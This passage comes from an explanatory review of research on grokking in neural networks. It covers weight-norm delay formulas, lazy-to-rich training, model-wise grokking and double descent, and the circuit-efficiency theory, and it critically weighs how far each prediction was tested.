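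That comparison cannot show whether the outputs or the norm caused the delay, because standard weights reduce both. The two explanations may also be compatible. In the two-weight model, training corrects the output only on the training example, so the wrong answer of 4 on the test example is left over from the starting weights. The large starting norm and the large leftover output are the same problem in that model, and weight decay fixes both. Jeffares and colleagues' settings are also consistent with a role for weight decay, which at their learning rate would take about 180,000 steps to undo a sixfold enlargement, roughly as long as the delay they saw.

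The need for much larger weights with cross-entropy is some evidence for the starting-outputs explanation. Squared error penalises any output that is far from 0 or 1, whereas cross-entropy depends only on how the ten outputs compare with one another, so enormous outputs need not raise the loss as long as the correct digit's is the largest. But the L and U curves also depend on the loss function, so the result is consistent with Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's explanation too. In the cross-entropy experiment in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, generalisation came entirely from the falling weight norm, as they would expect.

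If starting outputs do explain the MNIST result, the experiment is still valid and its recipe still produces grokking, but the link to grokking on arithmetic is weaker. Networks grok on modular addition from standard initial weights, without having their outputs scaled up a hundredfold. The delay on MNIST could then be a different phenomenon that produces a similar curve.

A commenter on another forum post suggested that the optimiser might be responsible. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the weight is. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.05 can change by its own size in about 50 steps, but a weight of 0.4 needs about 400. Networks with large weights therefore learn more slowly in relative terms. This could also affect the U, because Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used the same learning rate at every norm, and their large-norm networks may have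 been trained less effectively.

Another participant asked why this would slow generalising more than memorising. One possible answer is that networks normally learn both so quickly that nobody notices the gap, and slowing both makes it visible. That might account for a modest delay, but it cannot be the main explanation for Jeffares and colleagues' result, because weights six times as large would make relative learning about six times slower, while generalisation took about a thousand times longer. The suggestion is still a good reason to measure the U again with learning rates adjusted to the norm.

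Weight decay may not be essential either. In *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network*, the MNIST network grokked without any explicit weight decay, so something else must have moved it towards a better solution. The paper's explanation is that networks with standard initial weights first learn the smooth, slowly varying parts of a function, which matter most for classifying images, while networks with large initial weights fit finer detail early on. The run with standard weights did not grok, as expected under this explanation, but it also used a different optimiser and a learning rate 20 times as high.

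*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) offers a broader explanation, in which large weights matter mainly because they keep the network close to a linear model with fixed features early in training. In *Deep Grokking*, the weight norm fell along nearly the same path in two networks that generalised very differently, which is hard to explain if the norm alone determines when a network generalises. Enlarging the weights while forcing the initial outputs to zero would separate the effects of the two. If generalisation is still delayed, large initial outputs cannot be the cause.

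## How long the delay lasts and how to remove it: further weight-norm predictions

If oversized weights cause grokking and weight decay ends the delay by shrinking them, the length of the delay should depend on how fast they shrink. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark derived a formula for this length in the same paper as their MNIST experiment. They also tried keeping the weight norm small throughout training, which should nearly eliminate grokking if their explanation is right.

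### A formula for the delay

Once a network fits its training data, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so almost nothing but weight decay changes the weights. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. If the norm starts at w₀, then after t steps it is

w(t) = w₀(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ w₀e^(−ηλt)

If the network generalises when its norm reaches w_c, the delay is

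t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

Suppose someone trains a network with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, starting from a norm eight times the target. Each step removes one ten-thousandth of the norm, and ln 8 is about 2.08, so the delay is about 20,800 steps. Doubling the weight decay would halve the delay, and without any weight decay the network would never generalise. Doubling the initial norm would add only about 6,900 steps, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the norm.

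The formula ignores the end of the process, when the weights become small enough for the training loss to rise and the gradient to resist further shrinking. For a toy addition task, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark worked out a longer version:

t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηλ)

L is how far the logarithm of the norm has to fall, h is how much disorder the embeddings have to lose, and θ is an angle that shrinks with more training data. More data therefore shortens the delay, and with too little data the network never reaches the solution that generalises. Power and colleagues had already observed both patterns, so the longer formula explains them but did not predict them. In both versions of the formula, the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay.

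### Tests of the inverse law

In the first test, a small student network learned from 100 examples to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, which had the same shape and fixed random weights. The student's weights started at twice the standard scale, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark varied its weight decay from 0.03 to 1. The time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on weight decay, but the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. A student whose weights started at half the standard scale generalised quickly whatever the weight decay.

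This task has numerical outputs, so "accuracy" here means the share of outputs within 0.01 of the teacher's. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues warn in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that such accuracy curves can mislead, because their shape depends on the measure chosen.

The second test, on modular addition, does not have this problem. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table, and the inverse law held over roughly two orders of magnitude in both weight decay and training time. Some random initializations consistently took longer than others, but each followed the law.

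On MNIST, with 1,000 images and an initialisation scale of 9, the law held only for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1. Stronger decay interfered with training. With weaker decay, the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts, which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute to some implicit regularisation, a tendency of training itself to produce simpler solutions. They explain their molecule network the same way, since it generalised after about 10,000 steps without any weight decay.

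The inverse law was a fairly safe prediction. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark point out that Aitor Lewkowycz and Guy Gur-Ari had found it in 2020 for ordinary training, where the time to reach the best test performance was also inversely proportional to weight decay. Many rival theories imply it too. If only weight decay is still moving the weights, doubling it halves the time they take to move a given distance, whether or not their norm matters. The logarithm is more distinctive, but these three tests varied the weight decay and did not check it.

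Manir and Rupa later measured the delay at several strengths of weight decay, without deriving a law. For a four-layer network trained with ordinary gradient descent and momentum, delay times weight decay came out nearly constant, as the formula requires:

| Weight decay | Mean delay over three runs (steps) | Delay × weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 220,000 | 22.0 |
| 0.0005 | 45,333 | 22.7 |
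| 0.001 | 25,333 | 25.3 |

The prediction fitted their transformer less well. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the mean delay from about 203,000 steps to 35,000, but raising it further to 2.0 increased the delay to 65,000.

They also found a difference that the formula cannot explain. Networks with ReLU units took 196,800 steps on average to generalise after fitting their data, while networks with GELU units, a smoother alternative, took 45,600 with the same learning rate and weight decay. In one recorded run of each kind, the norms started at the same value and were within 8% of each other when the networks grokked, so the formula gives almost the same delay for both. The difference presumably comes from the gradient, which the formula leaves out.

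### Holding the norm fixed

Networks learning arithmetic grok even from standard initial weights, which don't seem too large. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tracked the norm of a transformer learning addition modulo 113 and found that it rose while the network memorised, peaked during overfitting, and fell below its starting value by the time the network generalised. If the rise causes the delay, preventing the rise should remove the delay. They started the network at 0.8 times the standard scale and held its norm constant. Training and test accuracy then rose together, and grokking almost disappeared.

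This experiment changes the norm directly, so it is better evidence about causes than the inverse law, but it is less impressive as a prediction. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark write in one place that the theory guided the experiment and in another that the result was "a byproduct". To draw the L and U curves for this task, they also had to train the same kind of network at many fixed norms, so they may have seen the result before they thought of it as a test. The theory doesn't specify 0.8 as the right scale, and researchers already knew that strong regularisation could remove the delay.

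A much more thorough version appeared in June 2026. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first let a two-layer network learn addition modulo 59 freely and recorded its norm when it grokked, which was about 54.6. They then retrained it from the same random starts, letting it memorise before fixing its norm at a chosen multiple of that value. Each row gives the median of 16 runs at a learning rate of 0.001:

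| Norm held at this multiple of its usual value | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network generalised at every norm, including those above w_c, the supposed target. If it had to shrink to w_c before it could generalise, the runs at 1.15 and 1.30 would have failed. The longer runs showed that a high norm only delays grokking. Truong and colleagues had concluded from shorter runs that a high norm prevents it, because no network held at 1.30 had generalised by 20,000 steps.

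The delay grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each additional 10%, up to about 1.25 times the usual norm. Truong and colleagues fitted this law to the measurements and left its derivation to future work. The law does not contradict the logarithm in the delay formula, because that formula describes a norm that is free to shrink.

In their controls, holding the norm low sped up generalisation, but no more than stronger weight decay that produced the same norm. The disappearance of grokking at a scale of 0.8 in the 2022 experiment may therefore be another case of strong regularisation removing the delay. Starting with a low norm and then training freely made no difference, because the norm drifted back to its usual path. The slow runs at high norms are stronger evidence that the norm matters, since weight decay only lowers the norm and could not have produced them.

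The effect depends on the architecture and the task. The effect was even steeper in a small transformer without layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network. With layer normalisation, holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two, presumably because the rescaling cancels most of the effect of larger weights. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few bits hidden among many, a high fixed norm had no more effect than weak weight decay would have had.

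### Grokking while the norm rises

Kumar and colleagues found a case of grokking that a falling weight norm cannot explain. They trained a two-layer network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked even though its norm rose during training. According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha reported in 2024 that grokking can also occur with a rising norm and no weight decay on MNIST and film reviews, two of the datasets used to support the norm theory.

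Kumar and colleagues attribute grokking to a shift from lazy to rich training. A network trains lazily when its outputs change a great deal while its internal features hardly change. It then behaves like a linear model built on whatever features its random starting weights happened to give it:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here f is the output for input x, w is the current weights and w₀ is the initial weights. A linear model of this kind can fit the training data and still do badly on new examples. In rich training, the network changes its features to suit the task. On this account, grokking occurs when that change happens late. Large initial weights make a network lazier, which would explain why they delay generalisation.

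Kumar and colleagues used this theory to predict which training-set sizes would produce grokking. They chose a task in which the answer is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. Earlier theoretical work implied that a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn such a rule, while a network that learns features needs only on the order of D. They therefore expected grokking at sizes between the two. The network failed to generalise with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalised without a delay with 500.

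They also tried to separate laziness from norm by multiplying the network's output by a constant, which makes the network more or less lazy without changing its starting weights. As they lowered the constant, grokking on MNIST gradually disappeared, even though the initial norm was as large as before. This shows that the initial norm alone does not determine the delay. A defender of the norm theory could reply that a network whose outputs are scaled down needs larger weights to fit the same data, so a starting norm that used to be too large may now be about right.

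Kumar and colleagues refute the claim that grokking always requires a falling norm, but they do not show that the norm is irrelevant when weight decay is present. They call their own mechanism, the lazy-to-rich shift, sufficient but not necessary, because a transformer trained with AdamW soon stopped behaving like the linear model and still grokked. They say that their theory "exactly predicts" the inverse law, because Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari had proved that weight decay changes a network's features at a rate proportional to its strength. But the law had already been measured, so their theory explains a known result rather than predicting a new one. Since both theories account for the law, it is not evidence for one over the other.

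In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu and colleagues raise a different objection. Many ReLU networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all their weights by a positive number c multiplies every output by a fixed power of c. Suppose a two-layer network scores an image 2 for "seven" and 1 for "one". Doubling all the weights changes the scores to 8 and 4, and halving them gives 0.5 and 0.25, but the answer is still "seven". Rescaling the weights therefore gives the same classifier at any other norm, including smaller ones, so the norm cannot limit what the network can express.

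The objection is strongest for cross-entropy. It is weaker for the main MNIST experiment, which uses squared error, because weights that are too small cannot fit the data under that loss.

On modular addition, Lyu and colleagues also tested whether large weights delay generalisation even without large initial outputs. They set the last layer to zero, which made the initial outputs zero, and found that enlarging the other weights by up to 100 times still delayed generalisation. They then proved that, for homogeneous networks with a large initialisation scale α and small weight decay λ, the early phase of training ends at a time close to (1/λ) ln α. This has the same form as the 2022 formula, but the proof does not assume a Goldilocks zone.

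### Delay laws from 2025 and 2026

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties on complicated solutions. One favoured sparse weights, most of which are zero, and another favoured low-rank weight matrices, which have a simpler structure. Networks learning addition modulo 97 still grokked, and smaller penalties or learning rates lengthened the delay. With the sparsity penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose while the network generalised.

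Notsawo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the time the penalty takes to act is proportional to 1/(ηβ), where β is its strength. The network then generalises late if the penalty favours the right kind of solution. For weight decay, this law came after the measurements. For the other penalties, the paper presents the modular-addition experiment first, as motivation for the theorem, so there is no sign the law came before the data. Because the theorem applies to many other penalties, the inverse law looks even less specific to weight norm.

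Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, published three months before the fixed-norm experiments by an overlapping group, returned to ordinary weight decay. They measure the delay from the moment the network has memorised its data:

delay ≈ (1/γ) ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

Here θ_mem is the set of weights at memorisation, θ_post is the set after generalisation, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, the formula gave an average of 1,251 steps and the measured delay was 1,000. But the researchers took γ and the final norm from the runs whose delay they were calculating, so this was not a forecast. They also report a method that estimates the delay as soon as the network has memorised, which makes it a fairer test. Its average error over 60 runs was about 35%.

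The derivation came after the inverse law was known, and new tests of it have given mixed results. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 should have cut the time to generalise tenfold, but cut it only sixfold, from 12,700 steps to 2,100, though these counts include the time spent memorising. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should have made training about ten times longer, but the average rose from 1,760 steps to about 100,000. Truong and colleagues fit a straight line to the learning-rate results and treat its good fit as confirmation, but proportionality requires a line through zero, and theirs gives a negative training time at the largest learning rate.

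They also say that AdamW shrinks the weights 41% faster than weight decay alone would, because they measured a γ of about 0.0014 and expected 0.001. But the expected value seems to be wrong. At these settings, weight decay multiplies the norm by 0.999 at each step, and therefore the squared norm by about 0.998, so the expected rate is about 0.002. The measured shrinkage was slower than weight decay alone would produce, which makes sense if fitting the training data counteracts the decay.

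The same paper includes a theorem that grokking requires a higher norm at memorisation than after generalisation. The theorem applies only to training with weight decay, so Kumar and colleagues' networks do not contradict it. Its proof covers only delays caused by the shrinking norm, so it does not rule out other causes.

The firmest result is Xu and colleagues' proof for ridge regression. Their model has more adjustable weights than training examples, and it groks for the same reason as the model with two weights: fitting the data leaves some combinations of weights uncorrected, and only weight decay shrinks them. In the simplest version, with random Gaussian inputs, the test error cannot reach a threshold ε before step

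t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν² / (8mε)] / (2.02ηλ)

Here m is the number of weights, n is the number of examples and ν² is the variance of the starting weights. For m = 1,000, n = 100, ν² = 1, ε = 0.01, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the bound is about 12,000 steps. Multiplying the starting variance by ten adds about 11,400 steps. In experiments, the delay depended inversely on weight decay and logarithmically on the starting weights, as predicted. Xu and colleagues present the bounds before the experiments, but others had measured the inverse dependence years earlier. Xu and colleagues add a proof and also check the logarithmic dependence.

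Their model is linear with fixed features and has no rich phase, so the lazy-to-rich theory cannot explain its delay. A shrinking norm cannot explain grokking in Kumar and colleagues' networks, because the weight norm rose as they grokked. Grokking therefore has at least two possible causes, and a theory can be right about one without covering every case.

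## Grokking predicted for other small tasks and for model size

While others were developing the weight-norm theory, two groups suggested new settings where grokking might occur. In August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum argued that tasks that networks learn suddenly should show grokking when training data are scarce. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argued that delayed generalisation should also appear as networks get larger.

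### Sudden learning with too little data

A network trained on 95% of the modular addition table doesn't grok, because its training and test losses fall together. Both stay high for a while and then drop abruptly, which Nanda calls a phase change. He proposed that grokking is what a phase change looks like when the training data are limited and some regularisation is present.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the reasoning, which they label as speculation, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Memorising gets more complicated with every extra example, whereas a general rule stays the same size, so above some amount of data the rule is simpler and regularisation favours it. But the rule is harder to reach, so the network memorises first. With a constant supply of new examples, memorising doesn't help, and training and test loss improve together when the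 network finds the rule late in training. The circuit-efficiency theory later drew on this comparison of how memorising and general rules scale with data, and on Davies and colleagues' work.

The rule may be hard to learn because it needs several parts that are useless alone. For example, a network might have to continue a repeated stretch in a random sequence, such as 8 3 1 9 … 8 3 1. One component can record which symbol came before each position, and another can use that record to find the 9 that followed the earlier 1 and copy it. Neither lowers the loss without the other, so training does little to develop either until rough versions of both exist. After that, each improvement to one makes the other more useful, and learning speeds up.

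Nanda and colleagues tried three tasks besides modular addition. Two of the networks were attention-only transformers, which have the layers that move information between positions but not the layers that process each position separately.

| Task | Network | Size of the limited training set |
|---|---|---|
| Add two five-digit numbers | One-layer transformer | 700 |
| Continue a repeated stretch of a random sequence | Two-layer, attention-only | 512 |
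| Pick out the only number above 9 in a sequence | One-layer, attention-only | 512 |

With new random examples at every step, all three networks learned abruptly and their training and test losses coincided. With the limited training sets, training loss fell first and test loss dropped much later. For addition, the network trained on fewer than one in ten million of the roughly ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers, whereas Power and colleagues' best-known network had trained on half of its table. Grokking evidently does not depend on filling gaps in a nearly complete table.

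Nanda says the modular addition curve led him to the hypothesis and that he then ran the grokking experiments on other tasks, so the results seem to have temporal and use novelty. But he chose two of the tasks because they needed particular mechanisms, and he found the training set size for addition, 700 examples, by searching manually between sizes where the network only memorised and sizes where it generalised easily. The hypothesis implies that a suitable size exists but doesn't specify it. The 2023 paper presents the three tasks as further evidence that limited data matter, not as predictions.

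It also calls limited data "necessary and sufficient" for grokking on the repeated-sequence and number-picking tasks, which is too strong. With very little data a network never generalises, and these experiments kept weight decay fixed, so they can't show that limited data are enough without weight decay.

The prediction was not very risky either, because even someone who rejected Nanda's hypothesis could have expected these tasks to grok, based on earlier findings about scarce data by Power and colleagues and by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues.

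The hypothesis is distinctive in the role it gives to sudden learning. A test of that role would take tasks that networks learn gradually from unlimited data and check that networks do not grok them when data are limited. Nanda and colleagues did not report such a comparison. The ridge regression that Xu and colleagues analysed is probably a counterexample, because a linear model has no interlocking parts to assemble but still generalises late.

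The evidence on regularisation is mixed. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks did not grok on modular addition without it. Dropout worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty favouring sparse weights never produced grokking in their experiments, although Notsawo and colleagues later induced grokking with one. Some runs have grokked without weight decay, including Power and colleagues' most famous one, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that slingshots acted as a hidden form of regularisation in these cases. That may be right, but the hypothesis becomes harder to refute as more things are counted as regularisation.

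Their strongest evidence about the mechanism comes from analysing the inside of a trained network. They found that a network adding modulo 113 represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotating around a circle. It uses a few frequencies, five in their main example. To track how much the network relied on this rule, they deleted those frequencies from its outputs and measured how much its training loss worsened. The reliance grew steadily well before test accuracy jumped, and the jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. This steady growth is hard to reconcile with Millidge's random walk.

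### Double descent

Davies and colleagues started from a different phenomenon, double descent, in which test error can fall a second time as a model keeps growing. In the textbook picture, error on new data falls only once, then rises as larger models overfit. The peak between the two falls usually comes where the model is just large enough to fit its training data.

A straight line drawn through ten noisy measurements misses most of the points but follows the trend. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through all ten points in only one way, usually with wild swings between them. A polynomial with a thousand coefficients can pass through them in infinitely many ways, and a fitting method that keeps the coefficients small may produce a much smoother curve.

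Belkin and others described double descent for model size in 2018, and by 2020 Nakkiran and others had also found it over training time. Power and colleagues thought grokking was different, because it happens long after the network has fitted its training data. Davies and colleagues proposed instead that both occur because a network learns different patterns at different speeds.

### A model of fast and slow patterns

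In their model, a pattern is any way of getting examples right, such as memorising them or applying a rule. The probability that pattern i gets a training example right at time t follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

Here γᵢ is the pattern's ceiling, αᵢ is its learning speed and bᵢ is the time at which it reaches half its ceiling. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does:

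training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each pattern also has a score gᵢ for how well it generalises. Test accuracy is the average score of the patterns that succeed on an example, weighted by how often each combination succeeds. But one pattern is "preferred", to represent the network's built-in bias towards certain solutions, and whenever it succeeds, only its score counts.

Two patterns are enough to produce grokking. Suppose that one, memorising, has a speed of 3, reaches its halfway point at 2,000 steps and never generalises (g = 0). The other, the general rule, has a speed of 0.2, reaches its halfway point at 50,000 steps, always generalises (g = 1) and is preferred. Both have a ceiling of 1, and t is measured in thousands of steps.

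| Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 100% | 2% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 70,000 | 100% | 98% |

Double descent needs a third pattern, a heuristic that the network learns very early and that works fairly well on new data. Test accuracy rises with the heuristic, falls as memorising takes over and rises again with the slow rule. Davies and colleagues could switch between grokking and double descent by changing only the ceilings of the heuristic and the slow rule.

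They also found a small heuristic in a grokking run. Early on, a network trained on division modulo 97 learns that zero divided by anything is zero. This rule covers about 1% of the problems, and guessing gets about 1% right, so test accuracy briefly doubles to about 2%. Accuracy on the remaining problems then drops below chance, probably because each answer appears only once for a given dividend or divisor. An answer the network has memorised for one problem is therefore wrong for every unseen problem with the same dividend or the same divisor. Power and colleagues' published curve has the same bump, though they did not comment on it.

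The model is a weak explanation of grokking because its assumptions already contain the result. The 48,000-step gap in the example comes directly from the two halfway points, and without the assumption that the network prefers the rule, test accuracy would level off at 50%. The model describes how learning speeds could produce both curves, but not why a general rule should be learned slowly or why the network should prefer it. It could also fit many curves that nobody has seen, because it has four adjustable numbers for every pattern.

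### Grokking across model sizes

Davies and colleagues predicted that grokking should occur across model sizes, just as double descent does. They reasoned from a separate claim that patterns develop with model size much as they do with training time. Among networks trained for the same number of steps, medium-sized ones should fit the training data without generalising, and only larger ones should do both. They call this model-wise grokking.

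To test the prediction, they trained two-layer transformers on division modulo 97, mostly for 400,000 steps, and varied the length of the embeddings. As the networks grew, test loss fell, rose sharply around the size at which they could fit the training set, and then fell again. Test accuracy caught up with training accuracy only in networks much larger than needed to fit the training set. The published curves are smoothed and each point comes from a single network, so they don't show how much the result varies between random starts.

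Weight decay can hardly have contributed to this result. At the settings Davies and colleagues give, it would have shrunk an unused weight by only about 0.4% in 400,000 steps. The result is therefore as hard to explain with theories that rely on weight decay as Power and colleagues' best-known run.

The result was new when Davies and colleagues predicted it, and nothing suggests that they used it to build their theory. They had already reported it at a 2022 workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, so the prediction is older than the version posted in March 2023. But the workshop paper announced the prediction and the result together, so no public record shows that the prediction came first.

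This prediction was only modestly risky, because double descent was already known to occur over both model size and training time. Anyone who thought grokking was related to double descent had good reason to expect the same of grokking. People who rejected the comparison might have expected it too, since a larger network may learn the rule in fewer steps. The prediction also doesn't specify which sizes should show the effect or how wide the gap should be, so after a failed experiment, researchers could have tried other sizes instead of abandoning the theory.

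### Later tests of the size prediction

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, also found model-wise grokking on addition modulo 113, using 11 random starts for each setting. It appeared only with the smaller training sets. A network with a hidden size (the width of its internal layers) of 64 generalised almost perfectly with 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000.

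Huang and colleagues' theory, which extends circuit efficiency to different model sizes, also predicted when double descent would occur. Very small networks cannot memorise everything, so they have to learn some of the rule. Medium-sized ones can and do memorise the whole training set, and larger ones generalise again. Test accuracy fell to zero at hidden sizes from 24 to 40 with 2,600 examples, but only dipped with 3,000. Huang and colleagues then predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip, and when they switched to (a + b)² modulo 113, accuracy at a hidden size of 24 fell to zero. This tested the theory more specifically than the original experiment, because they had predicted which change to the task would strengthen the effect. They still described the proposed equivalence of model size and training time as unverified.

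Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, asked at what model size ordinary grokking begins. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the division table for various prime moduli, with ten random starts for each setting. They also timed how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers. Small networks generalised with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. Grokking began near the size at which memorising became faster than generalising, typically about a third below that size. This supports Davies and colleagues' idea of competing learning speeds.

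It also suggests a less interesting reason for model-wise grokking. For modulus 97, Song and Ye's fitted formulas come to roughly

epochs to memorise ≈ 2.94 × e^(609,000/P)

epochs to generalise ≈ 1.01 × 10⁸ × P^(−1.11)

where P is the number of parameters and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,300 | 290 |
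| 200,000 | 62 | 130 |
| 400,000 | 13 | 61 |

Model-wise grokking appears if training stops at 100 epochs, when the smallest network has neither memorised nor generalised, the middle one has only memorised and the largest has generalised. If training continues to 1,000 epochs, all three generalise and the effect disappears. The formulas are rough fits from a different training set-up, so they don't show that Davies and colleagues' smaller networks would have generalised eventually. But model-wise grokking can be ordinary grokking cut off at a fixed time, with no deeper equivalence between size and time. Training every network until its test accuracy stops changing would help to separate the two explanations.

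Song and Ye made a riskier prediction of their own. They fitted their formulas to primes from 97 to 139 and extrapolated to larger ones. The two times stop crossing at about 168, so no network of any size should grok consistently above that. They found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The trend was right, and the predicted cut-off was somewhat too low but within their margin of error (149 to 193).

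Later work gives less support to the claim that grokking and double descent share a cause. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separated each network into its final layer and everything before it, which they call the representation. In grokking on arithmetic, the final layer quickly fitted the training examples, while the representation improved slowly from early in training. This agrees with Davies and colleagues' account of fast and slow learning.

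Their example of double descent over training time was different. They used the usual method of giving some training images wrong labels. The representation got worse as test accuracy fell, and during the recovery the wrong labels increasingly drove the changes to the final layer. With correct labels, the double descent disappeared. The idea of a general pattern that is learned slowly and eventually becomes dominant does not fit this well. The mechanism behind double descent in deep networks is still not fully understood, according to *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026).

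## The circuit-efficiency theory and its prediction about memorising and generalising

Davies and colleagues assumed that training favours a general rule over memorised answers, but their model did not explain why. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that weight decay favours the rule because it produces more confident answers than memorising does for the same weight norm. They derived four predictions from this idea and reported that experiments confirmed all four. They knew of no other explanation of grokking that had led to such surprising predictions in advance.

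### Circuits and efficiency

In this theory, a circuit is any internal mechanism a network uses to compute its output from its input. One family of circuits memorises the training examples, and another applies a rule that also works on new examples. Each circuit gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and the network adds up each answer's scores across its circuits. A function called softmax then turns the totals into probabilities.

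Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the weights:

L(θ) = −(1/D) Σ log[e^(z_y) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)] + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here D is the number of training examples, zₖ is the logit for answer k, z_y is the logit for the correct answer and λ is the strength of weight decay. In exact arithmetic, the first part, the cross-entropy, never reaches zero, even when the network gets every training example right. With 113 possible answers, a logit of 10 for the correct one and 0 for the rest gives a cross-entropy of about 0.005, and doubling that logit cuts it to about 0.0000002. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits up, which usually takes larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. The network settles where the two effects balance.

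A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm. Varma and colleagues compare circuits at equal logits and call the one with the smaller norm more efficient. They don't just divide the logit by the norm, because in many networks the logits grow faster than the norm when the weights are scaled up, so scaling alone would raise the ratio.

If the rule is more efficient, a network that has memorised its data can still lower its loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorised answers. On this account, grokking needs three ingredients:

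1. A generalising circuit exists, alongside a memorising circuit that also fits the training data.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

The theory treats the circuits as separate mechanisms that interact only when the network adds their logits. On the podcast AXRP (2024), Vikrant Varma called this "completely unrealistic", because the two kinds of circuit share many of the same weights, but he said the simplified model still made good predictions. The theory also assumes that no circuits lie between the two families. That is plausible for modular arithmetic but much less so for a task like language modelling, where a network needs many circuits, such as those for spelling and grammar.

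### A simulation built from the three ingredients

To check that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a model with little else. Its two circuits are fixed lookup tables that both give the right answer to every training example. On test examples, the generalising table is still right, but the memorising table gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Each table has a weight w that multiplies its logits, and training changes only these weights.

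The penalty on each table is proportional to P²w^(2/κ). P is the table's norm when w = 1, and κ, which stands in for the number of layers in a network, sets how fast outputs grow with the norm. In the main run, κ was 1.2, and P was 1 for the generalising table and 2 for the memorising one, so for equal output the memorising table's penalty was four times as large.

To make the generalising table learn slowly, they wrote each weight as the product of two subweights, an idea from a 2022 blog post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. The gradient for each subweight is proportional to the other, so when both are small, both change slowly. The first subweight started at 0 in both tables, and the second started at 1 in the memorising table and 0.005 in the generalising one. Since a weight at first grows in proportion to the square of its second subweight, the weights in the generalising table at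 first grew 40,000 times more slowly.

| Run | Generalising norm | Memorising norm | Generalising table's second subweight at the start | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | Falls late |
| Rule less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | Never falls |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | Falls with training loss |

With all three ingredients, the generalising table did not grow noticeably until about step 2,500. It then took over from the memorising table, and the total norm fell.

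Varma and colleagues also proved how the best solution divides the weight between circuits that give the same outputs on the training data. When κ is below 2, each circuit's share is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). For κ = 1.2 the exponent is −3, so a circuit with half the norm of another gets eight times its weight. The generalising table should therefore end up with eight times the memorising table's weight in the main run, and an eighth of it when the rule is less efficient. When κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the weight.

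The simulation shows that the three ingredients can produce a grokking curve, but the researchers put them in by hand, so it is no evidence that real networks contain them. It also doesn't explain the third ingredient, the slow development of generalising circuits, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question. Truong and colleagues say that circuit efficiency describes which solution the network ends up with, whereas their delay law describes how long the change takes. For image networks, Varma's group suggests that large initial weights cause the slow development, though Shah said he did not know why.

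### The critical dataset size

According to Varma and colleagues, whether the rule is more efficient in real networks depends on the amount of training data. Suppose a network has settled on the best weights for its training set, and is then retrained with one more example. On average, the retrained network can't be more efficient than the old one. If it were, its weights would have been better for the original training set too, because they would fit those examples about equally well with a smaller norm.

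When an example is added to the training set, a network that already answers it correctly doesn't need to change, so its efficiency stays the same. If the network answers wrongly, correcting the mistake takes extra norm, which makes it less efficient. Memorising therefore becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because a memorising circuit gets almost every new example wrong. A circuit that applies the rule gets new examples right and stays as efficient as before.

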